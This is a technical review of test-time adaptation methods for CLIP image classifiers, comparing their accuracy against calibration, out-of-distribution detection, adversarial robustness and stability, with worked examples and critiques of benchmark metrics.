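# Test-time adaptation of CLIP-style models: does higher accuracy cost calibration, robustness and out-of-distribution detection?

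## How CLIP classifies images and how test-time adaptation changes its predictions

Test-time adaptation (TTA) techniques change a trained model, or the output computed from it, while the model is classifying unlabelled data. This report covers TTA for vision-language models (VLMs), which map images and text into a shared space and classify an image by finding the class description closest to it. The best known VLM is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Researchers use TTA to make CLIP more accurate, usually by a few percentage points.

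*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared fifteen adaptation methods in a benchmark named TTA-VLM and concluded that accuracy gains often came with a loss of trustworthiness. The adapted models' probabilities matched their actual success rate less well, most of the methods tested offered little resistance to adversarial attacks, and images of unknown classes became harder to detect. Whether adaptation always causes these problems, or only some methods do, depends on how each method changes the scores that CLIP computes.

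### From an image to a probability

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs, raised each image's similarity to its own text, and lowered its similarity to the other texts in the batch. Because this training uses no fixed list of classes, the user supplies the class names when classifying an image, and CLIP scores each name as a possible caption.

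The image encoder turns the picture into a vector $v$. Each class name goes into a template such as "a photo of a [class]", and the text encoder turns the resulting phrase into a vector $t_c$, one per class. (The template matters a little: Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on the ImageNet dataset by using it in place of the bare class name, since captions on the internet are rarely a single word.) CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between $v$ and each $t_c$, which is the cosine of the angle between them and equals 1 when they point the same way. It divides each cosine by a constant $\tau$, the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

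$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}$$

CLIP predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. CLIP used this way, with a fixed template and no adaptation, is called "zero-shot" CLIP and is the baseline for the rest of this report.

The temperature looks like a technicality but does a great deal of work. Radford and colleagues learned it during training, starting from 0.07, with a cap so that it could never multiply the cosines by more than 100. At inference its value is 0.01, as Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) note in *C-TPT*, and dividing by 0.01 is the same as multiplying by 100. (Some papers write the formula with a multiplication, in which case $\tau$ is 100.) For any two classes $a$ and $b$ the denominator cancels, and the odds between them are

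$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(v,t_a)-\cos(v,t_b)}{0.01}\right)$$

A lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity therefore multiplies the odds by $e^1$, or about 2.7. A lead of 0.02 multiplies them by 7.4, and a lead of 0.05 by 148.

Suppose a photograph has cosines of 0.25 for "cat", 0.24 for "fox" and 0.22 for "dog". Dividing by the temperature of 0.01 gives 25, 24 and 22, and the softmax turns these into 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. With a temperature of 1, the same cosines would give 33.8%, 33.4% and 32.8%. The order is the same in both cases, so the accuracy is too. If an adjustment raises the cosine for "cat" from 0.25 to 0.27, the prediction is still "cat", but the confidence rises from 70.5% to 94.6%.

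The cosines affect the probabilities only through their differences. Subtracting 0.1 from all three cosines leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an image can receive a high confidence even if it doesn't closely resemble any of the descriptions.

### Test-time prompt tuning

Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the method that most later work extends or argues with. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) leaves both encoders alone and adjusts the prompt. Inside the text encoder the words "a photo of a" are four vectors of numbers, and nothing obliges those numbers to correspond to actual words. TPT treats them as adjustable parameters and tunes them afresh for each test image. Since the image has no label, the signal for tuning comes from the model's own predictions on altered copies of it:

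1. Make 64 views of the image. In TTA-VLM the first is a lightly altered version of the original and the other 63 come from AugMix, a procedure that blends several random distortions of a picture. Shu and colleagues themselves used AugMix for the fine-grained datasets and plain random crops for ImageNet and its variants.
2. Classify every view with the starting prompt, and compute the entropy of each set of probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes share it equally.
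3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, about six of them, and discard the rest. A random crop may have cut the object out of the picture, and a prediction on such a view is mostly noise.
4. Average the probabilities of the views that remain.
5. Take one gradient step on the four prompt vectors in the direction that lowers the entropy of this average.
6. Classify the original view with the new prompt. Then restore the old prompt for the next image.

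With $\theta$ for the prompt vectors and $B$ for the set of retained views, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{c}\bar p_\theta(c)\,\log \bar p_\theta(c), \qquad \bar p_\theta(c) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x_i \in B} p_\theta(c \mid x_i)$$

TPT averages the views' probabilities before computing the entropy, so the loss depends on whether the views agree. Suppose there are two classes, and one view gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each view has a low entropy, 0.33, but their average is an even split, which has the highest entropy possible for two classes, 0.69. To lower the loss, the new prompt has to make the views agree as well as make them certain. The loss falls just as far when the average concentrates on a wrong class, which is the root cause of the overconfidence that Yoon and colleagues found in TPT.

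Shu and colleagues tested several of these choices on CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Discarding the uncertain views raised average accuracy on ImageNet and four of its variants from 45.9% to 47.3%. Using more than about 64 views brought no further gain, and a second gradient step added only 0.4 points. They also tried tuning other parts of CLIP. Accuracy was highest when they tuned the prompt and lowest when they tuned the image encoder, which can distort the features CLIP learned in training.

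TPT is slower and uses more memory than zero-shot CLIP because it has to compute new text vectors for each image and backpropagate through the whole text encoder. Zero-shot CLIP computes its text vectors once and reuses them for every image. For 1,000 ImageNet images, Sheng and colleagues measured 441.5 seconds and 14.7 GB of graphics memory with TPT, compared with 70.5 seconds and 1.4 GB without adaptation.

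### Episodic and online adaptation

TPT is an *episodic* method because it adapts to each test image using only the information in that image, then restores the prompt. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) defines episodic adaptation slightly more loosely, as adaptation to a single batch. *Online* methods process a stream of images and carry information from earlier images to later ones, which can make later predictions better or worse. The order of the images makes no difference to an episodic method, apart from chance variation in the altered copies.

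In *DynaPrompt*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025) showed that TPT depends heavily on resetting the prompt after each image. They ran TPT on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, but started each image from the prompt left by the previous one. Accuracy began level with ordinary TPT and then fell close to 0%. In a second run, they used the true labels, which a deployed system would not have, to skip the update whenever the prediction was wrong. This version beat ordinary TPT. Earlier images therefore hold useful information about later ones, and the collapse came from updates on wrong predictions, each of which left the next image a slightly worse starting point.

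### What the other methods change

Several methods adapt only the text side of CLIP. In *Just Shift It*, Sui, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) argue that tuning a prompt is an indirect way to move the class vectors. Their method, TPS, instead learns a small shift to add to each $t_c$, using the same loss as TPT. It passes no gradient through the text encoder, and Sheng and colleagues found it about as fast as CLIP without adaptation. To address the collapse, Xiao and colleagues propose DynaPrompt, an online method that keeps a buffer of prompts. For each image, it updates only the prompts whose predictions are more certain than the initial prompt's and also change more when the image is altered. If no prompt qualifies, it adds a new one. DynaPrompt is the slowest method in the benchmark, at 1,157 seconds per 1,000 images.

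Three episodic methods keep TPT's general scheme but replace or extend its objective. C-TPT (Yoon et al.) adds a term that pushes the class vectors apart, which is meant to keep the model's confidence close to its accuracy. R-TPT lowers the entropy of each retained view separately instead of the entropy of their average, and gives more reliable views more weight in the final prediction. RLCF uses a CLIP model to score candidate answers and trains on those scores, as reinforcement learning does with a reward function.

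*Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization* (TTL; Imam, Gani and colleagues, 2024) adapts the image encoder, the part that Shu and colleagues had found least promising. It adds small low-rank matrices to the attention weights of three layers and updates only those matrices, in one step per image. They make up less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. The loss is again an entropy, but it is weighted and uses all 64 views.

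Other methods train nothing and change only how the views are combined. MTA, from *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024), looks for the point where the views' image vectors are densest, giving outlying views little weight, and compares that point with the ordinary class vectors. It needs only CLIP's final vectors, so it also works on a model behind a commercial interface. ZERO, from *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024), is simpler. It keeps the most confident views and sets the softmax temperature to zero, which gives each view's top class a probability of 1, so averaging the views amounts to counting votes. Sheng and colleagues left ZERO out of their calibration tests because it gives hard predictions without a confidence estimate. They also measured its speed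 and memory use against TPT's. ZERO used a ninth of the memory but took only 13% less time, whereas the original paper claimed it was almost ten times as fast.

The last large group keeps a memory of earlier test images. TDA, from Karmanov, Guan and colleagues (2024) in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, stores image vectors together with the labels that the model itself predicted for them. It holds two such caches. The positive cache contains confident predictions, and the negative cache contains uncertain ones, stored with classes that the image probably does not show. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule, which in words is

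score = CLIP's score + similarity to the positive cache − similarity to the negative cache

The caches act before the softmax, so they change the model's confidence as well as its ranking of the classes. According to *Towards Purified Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), these methods store each new image under its predicted class and, once a slot is full, drop the item with the highest entropy. A misclassified image with low entropy can therefore stay in the cache for a long time.

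DMN also stores the vectors of past images, and builds a new classifier for each test image from the stored vectors most relevant to it. BoostAdapter adds low-entropy views of the current image to its store of past ones. ECALP links test images and class descriptions in a graph and spreads labels along the links. The benchmark's other two online methods, OnZeta and DPE, keep running summaries. OnZeta tracks how often each class has come up and learns a representative image vector per class. DPE gradually updates one set of class prototypes for text and another for images. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, from 2026, replaces the cache with one prototype per class and reports 69.4% average accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 68.0% for TDA and 65.6% for CLIP.

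The groups overlap. DMN, BoostAdapter, DPE and DynaPrompt use AugMix views as well as history, while TDA, OnZeta and ECALP use one lightly altered version of each image. Some differences in accuracy between online methods may therefore come from the extra views rather than the memory.

### The usual test sets

Nearly all of this work uses the same fifteen datasets. The table gives their sizes and the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP with the ResNet-50 image encoder, an older convolutional network. Both sets of figures come from Sheng and colleagues. Many papers also report results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that makes CLIP more accurate.

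| Dataset | Content | Classes | Test images | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Caltech101 | general objects | 100 | 2,465 | 85.9% |
| Pets | cat and dog breeds | 37 | 3,669 | 83.6% |
| Cars | car models | 196 | 8,041 | 55.8% |
| Flowers | flower species | 102 | 2,463 | 61.7% |
| Food101 | dishes | 101 | 30,300 | 74.0% |
| Aircraft | aircraft variants | 100 | 3,333 | 15.7% |
| SUN397 | indoor and outdoor scenes | 397 | 19,850 | 58.8% |
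| DTD | textures | 47 | 1,692 | 40.4% |
| EuroSAT | satellite images of land use | 10 | 8,100 | 23.7% |
| UCF101 | human actions in video frames | 101 | 3,783 | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | objects and scenes | 1,000 | 50,000 | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 51.5% |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a standard classifier got wrong | 200 | 7,500 | 21.8% |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 200 | 30,000 | 56.1% |
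| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 1,000 | 50,889 | 33.3% |

The first ten datasets are called "fine-grained", although the label suits the aircraft and flower datasets better than Caltech101. They test whether a method copes with very different sets of classes. The last four test natural distribution shift. Their classes all come from ImageNet, but the images look different or are unusually hard. The correct class is still among the candidates, so a sketch of a violin can be classified as "violin".

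An image of an unknown class has no right answer among the candidates. If the candidates are 37 breeds of cat and dog and the picture shows a horse, the softmax still assigns the 37 breeds probabilities that sum to 1. The best a system can do is detect that the image belongs to none of them, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The literature also uses "OOD" for images of known classes under distribution shift. Shu and colleagues apply the term to the four ImageNet variants, and Sheng and colleagues use it in both senses within one paper, as a heading for average accuracy on those variants and as the name for detecting unknown classes. A method with a higher "OOD average" may therefore be worse at OOD detection.

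In both situations, the person using the output has little besides the confidence to judge it by. Yoon and colleagues name medical diagnosis and autonomous vehicles as areas where people already use CLIP and where it matters to know how uncertain a prediction is. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier is from perfect calibration, in which 80% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. AUROC measures how well confidence separates known classes from unknown ones. One common use of confidence is selective classification, which *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026) describes as abstaining from a prediction after the model has made it. For example, a clinic might accept CLIP's label when the confidence is at least 90% and send every other image to a specialist. With two candidate classes, a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity gives a confidence of 73%, and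 a lead of 0.022 gives 90%. If adaptation widens the lead from 0.01 to 0.022 on right and wrong answers alike, the clinic now accepts all of those labels without a specialist's review, including the wrong ones, even though the model's accuracy has not changed.

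## How calibration, OOD detection, robustness and stability are measured

Calibration error reflects changes like the one in the clinic example, where confidence rose but accuracy did not. Tests of OOD detection, robustness and stability measure other failures, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Expected calibration error

With $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat P$ for the confidence, Yoon and colleagues write perfect calibration as

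$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

A test set has too few images at any exact confidence to check this directly. ECE therefore sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the averages within each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{S}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$S$ is the number of images, $B_m$ is the set of images in bin $m$, acc is the share of correct answers in that bin, and conf is the mean confidence in that bin. Sheng and colleagues use 20 bins, each 0.05 wide.

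Suppose a model classifies 20 images. It gives ten of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets seven right, and it gives the other ten a confidence of 0.6 and gets six right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.2 in the first group and equals it in the second. Each group holds half the images, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, which most papers would report as 10%.

Here ECE equals the plain difference between mean confidence (0.75) and accuracy (13 out of 20, or 0.65). It can be larger than that difference but never smaller, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the plain difference and not in ECE:

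$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{S}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| = \bigl|\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}\bigr|$$

If eight of the predictions made with 0.6 confidence had been correct instead of six, accuracy and mean confidence would both be 0.75, but ECE would be 0.20.

A model with a confidence of 1 on every image has an ECE equal to its error rate. At the accuracies of zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50, that would be 14% on Caltech101 and 84% on Aircraft. Overconfidence can raise ECE far more on hard datasets, so an average over datasets depends heavily on them.

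ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If adaptation moves a bin from five points underconfident to five points overconfident, ECE stays the same. A reliability diagram shows the direction of the error because it plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Yoon and colleagues used one to show that TPT had become overconfident on the Cars dataset.

ECE also depends on the number of bins. In the version of the example with eight correct answers at 0.6, using two bins instead of 20 puts all the images in the upper bin, where accuracy and mean confidence agree, so ECE drops from 0.20 to zero. Narrow bins instead inflate ECE by counting chance variation as miscalibration. Among ten images at a confidence of 0.9, a perfectly calibrated model gets nine right on average, but the number varies enough that the expected gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.07. If a perfectly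 calibrated model spread its confidences evenly over 20 bins, its ECE would still be about 3.4% on the 1,692 images of DTD, compared with about 0.6% on the 50,000 images of ImageNet. This noise adds little when a model is off by ten points or more, but a one-point difference in ECE between two well-calibrated methods on DTD is probably noise.

Repeating the run doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) averages results over three random seeds and reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points for ECE. The seeds change the augmented views, but the test images stay the same.

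A more basic weakness of ECE is that it can be zero even when the confidence scores don't help separate reliable predictions from doubtful ones. Suppose the model in the example gives all 20 images a confidence of 0.65, its average accuracy. The images all fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. Because every score is the same, the clinic would have to accept either all the labels or none.

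The opposite problem arises when researchers compute ECE on a selected group of predictions. *SoC* (Fillioux, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) computes it only on wrong predictions, one pair of classes at a time, to show that O-TPT is overconfident when two classes are close in meaning (for example, "annual crop land" and "permanent crop land"). Accuracy among wrong predictions is always zero, so this "ECE" is just their mean confidence, which is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. It is useful for comparing how confident two methods are when they are wrong, but it doesn't measure calibration.

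### Other measures of calibration

Two older scores avoid bins altogether. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on the probability that the model gave to the true class, and the Brier score on the squared distance between the whole set of probabilities and the right answer:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i}\log p_{i,y_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i}\sum_{c}\,(p_{i,c}-y_{i,c})^2$$

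In the Brier formula, $y_{i,c}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A simpler "top-label" version uses only the predicted class. It squares the difference between the confidence in that class and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The table applies these scores to the 20 images, assuming two classes, so the other class gets the remaining probability. The answers are the same in every row, with seven of the first ten and six of the second ten correct.

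| Confidence for each group | ECE | Top-label Brier | NLL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.719 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 |
| 0.65 for all | 0 | 0.228 | 0.647 |

The last two rows have the same ECE. The Brier score and NLL are both better for the model that assigns higher confidence to the more accurate group, but only slightly, because the groups differ by just ten percentage points in accuracy. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes. With two classes, a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99 adds 4.6 to the NLL sum and one at 0.9999 adds 9.2, while the top-label Brier penalty cannot exceed 1.

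NLL and the full Brier score also reward accuracy, so an adapted model could improve on both scores while its calibration worsened. They are therefore poor measures of calibration alone, but good for deciding whether a gain in accuracy outweighs the accompanying overconfidence.

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range of measures for adapted CLIP: ECE, a Brier score, class-wise ECE and adaptive ECE. The paper prints the full Brier formula, but its values don't fit that formula. On Aircraft, it gives zero-shot CLIP a Brier score of 14.77% at an accuracy of about 24%. Under the full formula, every wrong answer scores at least 0.5, because the true class has at most as much probability as the predicted one, so 76% wrong answers would give a score of at least 38%. The published values are consistent with the top-label version, which doesn't reliably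 reward accuracy. A model that is nearly always wrong gets an excellent top-label score if its confidence is very low.

Class-wise ECE checks the probabilities of all classes, including those that the model did not predict. Adaptive ECE, as Liang and colleagues define it, does this as well, but it chooses the edges of the bins so that each holds about the same number of images:

$$\mathrm{AECE} = \frac{1}{RK}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_c(B_{r,c})-\mathrm{conf}_c(B_{r,c})\bigr|$$

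$K$ is the number of classes and $R$ the number of bins for each class. Putting equal counts in each bin is a sensible remedy for sparse bins, but averaging over classes hides nearly all of the effect that the papers are trying to measure. When Liang and colleagues applied TPT to CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder, average ECE rose from 4.33% to 11.30%, while adaptive ECE rose only from 0.95% to 0.98% and class-wise ECE from 1.03% to 1.05%. On ImageNet, adaptive ECE fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Each ImageNet picture has 999 wrong classes, nearly all with a correctly low probability, so averaging over them hides the inflated confidence in the predicted class. EuroSAT, with only ten classes, accounts for 63% of the zero-shot adaptive ECE summed over eleven datasets. Adaptive ECE alone would make TPT look harmless, but users act on the confidence in the predicted class, which standard ECE measures.

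ECE is the standard measure in this literature, and Yoon, Choi, Sheng and their colleagues all use it for their main comparisons. *O-TPT* (2025) also reports static calibration error, another name for the class-wise measure. Even Liang and colleagues do not report NLL. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) reports both NLL and the Brier score, but for CLIP models tuned by federated training, in which several devices train a shared model without pooling their data. None of these test-time adaptation results uses a score that measures accuracy and calibration together over the full set of probabilities.

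### OOD detection

To detect unknown classes, a system can rank images by confidence and reject the lowest-ranked ones. AUROC measures the quality of this ranking as the fraction of all pairs of one known-class and one unknown-class image in which the known-class image has the higher confidence. Ties count as half.

Suppose three images of known classes have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and three of unknown classes have 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Of the nine pairs of one known-class and one unknown-class image, the known-class image has the higher confidence in all but one (0.5 and 0.6). The AUROC is therefore eight out of nine, or 89%.

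Now suppose adaptation raises confidence to 0.99, 0.97 and 0.85 on the known images and to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 on the unknown ones. The images are still ranked in the same order, so AUROC is still 89%. Inflated confidence lowers AUROC only if it moves some unknown images above known ones in the ranking. If the unknown image at 0.90 had risen to 0.98, AUROC would have fallen to 78%. Poor calibration and poor OOD detection are therefore separate problems, although one training objective may cause both.

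AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not require a cut-off, but a deployed system does. A cut-off of 0.75 rejects all three unknown images before adaptation and only one afterwards, although AUROC is unchanged. AUROC also does not depend on how common unknown images are. Suppose a cut-off accepts 90% of known images and 10% of unknown ones. A tenth of the accepted images are unknown if the stream has equal numbers of each, and half are if it has nine unknown images for every known one.

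For each of the ten fine-grained datasets, TTA-VLM removes half of the classes from the list of candidates and treats images of those classes as unknown. It measures AUROC for episodic methods only. ZERO is included here, unlike in the calibration test, because AUROC needs only a ranking, and a share of votes would be enough for that. Removing candidates also makes it easier to classify the remaining images. Zero-shot CLIP's average accuracy on the known images is 61.4%, against 55.8% with the full lists, so the two sets of accuracies are not comparable.

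Known and unknown images come from the same dataset, so a method can't separate them by differences in camera or style. The unknown classes are also closely related to the known ones. For example, an image of a removed aircraft variant still shows an aircraft, and the method has to detect that this variant is not among the known classes. The test leaves out much easier cases, such as rejecting a horse when the known classes are cat and dog breeds.

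Zero-shot CLIP's AUROC on Aircraft is 31%, well below the 50% of guessing. In 69% of the pairs, the unknown aircraft got higher confidence than the known one. With more than 3,000 images, chance in the choice of images would move the figure by only about one point, so the reversal is systematic. Sheng and colleagues don't investigate the cause, but the softmax makes such a reversal possible because it depends only on the differences between cosines. If the list still holds three near-identical variants of one airliner, a photograph of one of them may have a cosine of 0.30 with each name, and CLIP gives each a probability of 33%. A photograph of an aircraft removed from the list may have cosines of 0.26, 0.22 and 0.22. It resembles every candidate less, yet its confidence is 96%.

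If this is the explanation, the Aircraft result reflects which variants happened to stay on the list as much as CLIP's ability to recognise novelty, and another split could give a very different result. Sheng and colleagues do not report which classes they removed. The reversal also distorts comparisons between methods. ZERO raises AUROC on Aircraft from 31% to 44%, which counts as a gain of 13 points. But 44% is closer to guessing, and a user who knew about the reversal would find the original 31% more informative. Without Aircraft, ZERO's average AUROC is 4.4 points below zero-shot CLIP's, instead of 2.6.

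### Robustness to attacks

An adversarial attack alters an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, with the aim of changing the prediction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for such an alteration step by step. At each step it computes how the model's loss on the true class $y$ would respond to a change in each pixel value, moves every value a little in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls back any value that has strayed too far from the original:

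$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Bigl(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\, \ell(x_t, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps each value within the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ of its original value. By the usual convention, a radius of 1/255 lets each colour value change by up to one level on the scale from 0 to 255. Changing one value this much has almost no effect, but a 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, and PGD can change each of them in the direction that increases the loss. In the earlier example, "cat" led "fox" by 0.01 in cosine similarity, so an attack only needs to shift the difference by slightly more than that. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly.

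Sheng and colleagues attack CLIP models with a ResNet encoder using a radius of 1/255 and seven steps, and those with a vision transformer using 4/255 and 100 steps. The attack on the vision transformers is much stronger, so robust accuracies for the two kinds of encoder are not comparable.

They compute every attack on unadapted CLIP and then give the altered images to each adapted system, because many methods contain steps, such as selecting views, that block the gradients PGD needs. This makes the comparison with zero-shot CLIP uneven, since the attack is tailored to zero-shot CLIP and not to the adapted systems. A method that classifies many distorted copies of an image may do well simply because the distortions break up a pattern designed for the undistorted image. An attacker who knew about the copies could look for a pattern that still works after distortion, for example by averaging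 gradients over many random distortions.

A method's accuracy under any single attack is an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst attack of the same radius. A transferred attack that lowers accuracy to nearly 0% is therefore enough to show that the method is not robust. If accuracy stays at 40%, a direct attack could still lower it to 5%.

The Aircraft column of the benchmark's robustness results also looks wrong. It lists a robust accuracy of 18.06% for zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16, which gets at most 0.16% on every other dataset. Sheng and colleagues report the same 18.06% for a different encoder, ViT-B/32, on ordinary Aircraft images. Six of the eight adaptation methods in the column also match their ViT-B/32 accuracies on ordinary images to two decimals, and the other two differ by 0.06 points. The column therefore probably contains accuracies measured without any attack. It accounts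 for nearly all of zero-shot CLIP's average robust accuracy of 1.82%.

### Stability of online methods

An unusual image in the stream can spoil an online method's later predictions on normal ones. To measure this, Sheng and colleagues run each method twice. One stream holds only normal images of known classes. The other also contains unknown-class or attacked images, and accuracy again counts only the normal ones. The difference is the measure of stability:

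$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{mixed}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}}$$

TDA, for instance, averages 58.05% on the clean stream and 56.45% when attacked images are present, so $\Delta$ is −1.60 points. Zero-shot CLIP has a $\Delta$ of exactly zero because it remembers nothing. (The column headings in the benchmark are confusing: "w/ adv." and "w adv." would both normally mean "with". The printed differences show that the first is the clean stream.)

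A small $\Delta$ means only that the unusual images did little harm to results on the rest, not that the method handles the unusual images correctly. The harm presumably also depends on their share of the stream. In the test with unknown classes, half the classes are unknown, so roughly half the images are unknown too if the classes are similar in size. Sheng and colleagues don't give the share of attacked images, so it is hard to say how a method would perform if one image in a hundred were attacked.

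All methods receive the images in the same fixed order. This is fair, but it does not show how much $\Delta$ would vary with another order, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points deserve little weight. Averages can also mislead. TDA's average loss of 1.6 points comes mostly from EuroSAT, where its accuracy falls by ten points. The benchmark also omits streams in which some classes are far more common than others, or in which images of one class arrive together, although either could fill a method's memory with an unrepresentative sample.

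## Four views on whether accuracy is gained at the expense of reliability

These measures can show that an adapted model is less reliable than zero-shot CLIP, but not why, and researchers disagree about the cause. Sheng and colleagues think lower reliability is often a result of pursuing accuracy (the trade-off view). Choi and colleagues blame one training objective, entropy minimisation, and expect a better objective to remove the problem (the objective view). Liang and colleagues think adaptation mostly inflates confidence, which can be corrected afterwards (the rescaling view). The defence view, which concerns only attacks, is that extra computation at test time can make CLIP more robust.

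### The trade-off view

Sheng and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some parts of *The Illusion of Progress?* than in others. They write in the abstract that accuracy gains "frequently" reduce trustworthiness, and in the conclusion they limit the claim to "many" methods, but in the introduction they say without qualification that TTA methods compromise trustworthiness. The qualified wording fits their evidence better, because results for fifteen methods can't show that every method must behave this way.

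Sheng and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to overconfidence. Methods designed to raise accuracy assign overly high probabilities to their predictions, which worsens calibration. They explain the weaker OOD detection in the same way: an adapted model is often very confident about images it should be uncertain about, sometimes more so than about images of known classes. They suggest a separate cause for online methods, where attacked images enter the memory and distort the stored information about each class. These explanations don't imply that the losses are unavoidable, and Sheng and colleagues call for more reliable methods.

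Robustness does not fit this view well. Sheng and colleagues list it among the things that methods lose in exchange for accuracy, but zero-shot CLIP with a vision transformer already misclassifies nearly every attacked image, so it has almost no robustness to lose. In their results, four of the eight episodic methods make CLIP more robust, and the rest add almost no robustness.

The view also depends on the accuracy gains being small. Sheng and colleagues found that most later methods improve little on TPT when compared under equal conditions. Some loss of calibration might be acceptable for a gain of ten points in accuracy, but it is harder to justify for one or two.

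### The objective view

According to Choi and colleagues, entropy minimisation is "structurally misaligned with calibration" for two reasons. The loss falls whenever a prediction becomes sharper, so minimising it raises confidence on ambiguous images as well as clear ones. TPT also applies the loss to the average prediction over augmented views, so it only indirectly controls the confidence the user sees, which is for the original image.

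Choi and colleagues criticise C-TPT and O-TPT for keeping this loss and adding a term to limit the damage. The criticism also applies to an earlier calibration method by two of the co-authors, Hyeonseo Jang and Kibok Lee, which keeps the loss too. Their replacement pulls the prediction for the original image towards the average prediction over its views. Confidence can rise when the views agree, but should stay low or fall when they conflict. Choi and colleagues expect accuracy and calibration to improve together. Their experiments cover only prompt tuning and measure only ECE, so they don't show how the new objective affects OOD detection, robustness or stability.

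*CLIPTTA* (Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues, 2025) objects to entropy minimisation on different grounds, arguing that adaptation should work the way CLIP's original training did. CLIP learned by comparing the images and captions in a batch with one another, whereas entropy minimisation resembles the training of an ordinary classifier, which learns to match each image to one label from a fixed list. An entropy loss treats each image separately, so nothing in it counteracts a growing preference for one class. Wrong predictions reinforce themselves until the model assigns nearly everything to a few classes, a failure known as class collapse. *Semantic Anchor Transport* (2024) points out that a model could even minimise the loss by assigning every image to the same arbitrary class.

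The CLIPTTA loss compares each image with the captions predicted for the whole batch, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as predictions concentrate on one class. Lafon and colleagues expect the loss to improve accuracy, stability and out-of-distribution detection together, but they do not report calibration.

Their argument applies less directly to TPT than to online methods. In their experiments, the model keeps its changes from one batch to the next, whereas TPT resets after every image, which stops errors from building up. The CLIPTTA loss is itself an entropy, computed over the captions predicted in the batch instead of the full list of classes. Its success would be evidence against the usual form of entropy minimisation, but not against lowering entropy in general.

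### The rescaling view

Liang and colleagues start from the same small accuracy gains that Sheng and colleagues criticise. TPT changes accuracy only slightly but raises calibration error a great deal, so they infer that it mainly changes confidence. This inference could be wrong, because two models can have equal accuracy but be right about different images. They therefore tested it by keeping TPT's predicted class for each image and replacing TPT's confidence with zero-shot CLIP's. This removed most of the added calibration error.

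Replacing the adapted model's confidence with zero-shot CLIP's pairs one model's prediction with another's confidence. The proposed method, CoTS, instead divides the adapted model's logits (the cosines after division by CLIP's own temperature) by a second temperature, chosen for each image so that the adapted model's confidence on augmented views matches zero-shot CLIP's. Changing the temperature doesn't change any predicted class, so the correction can't reduce accuracy.

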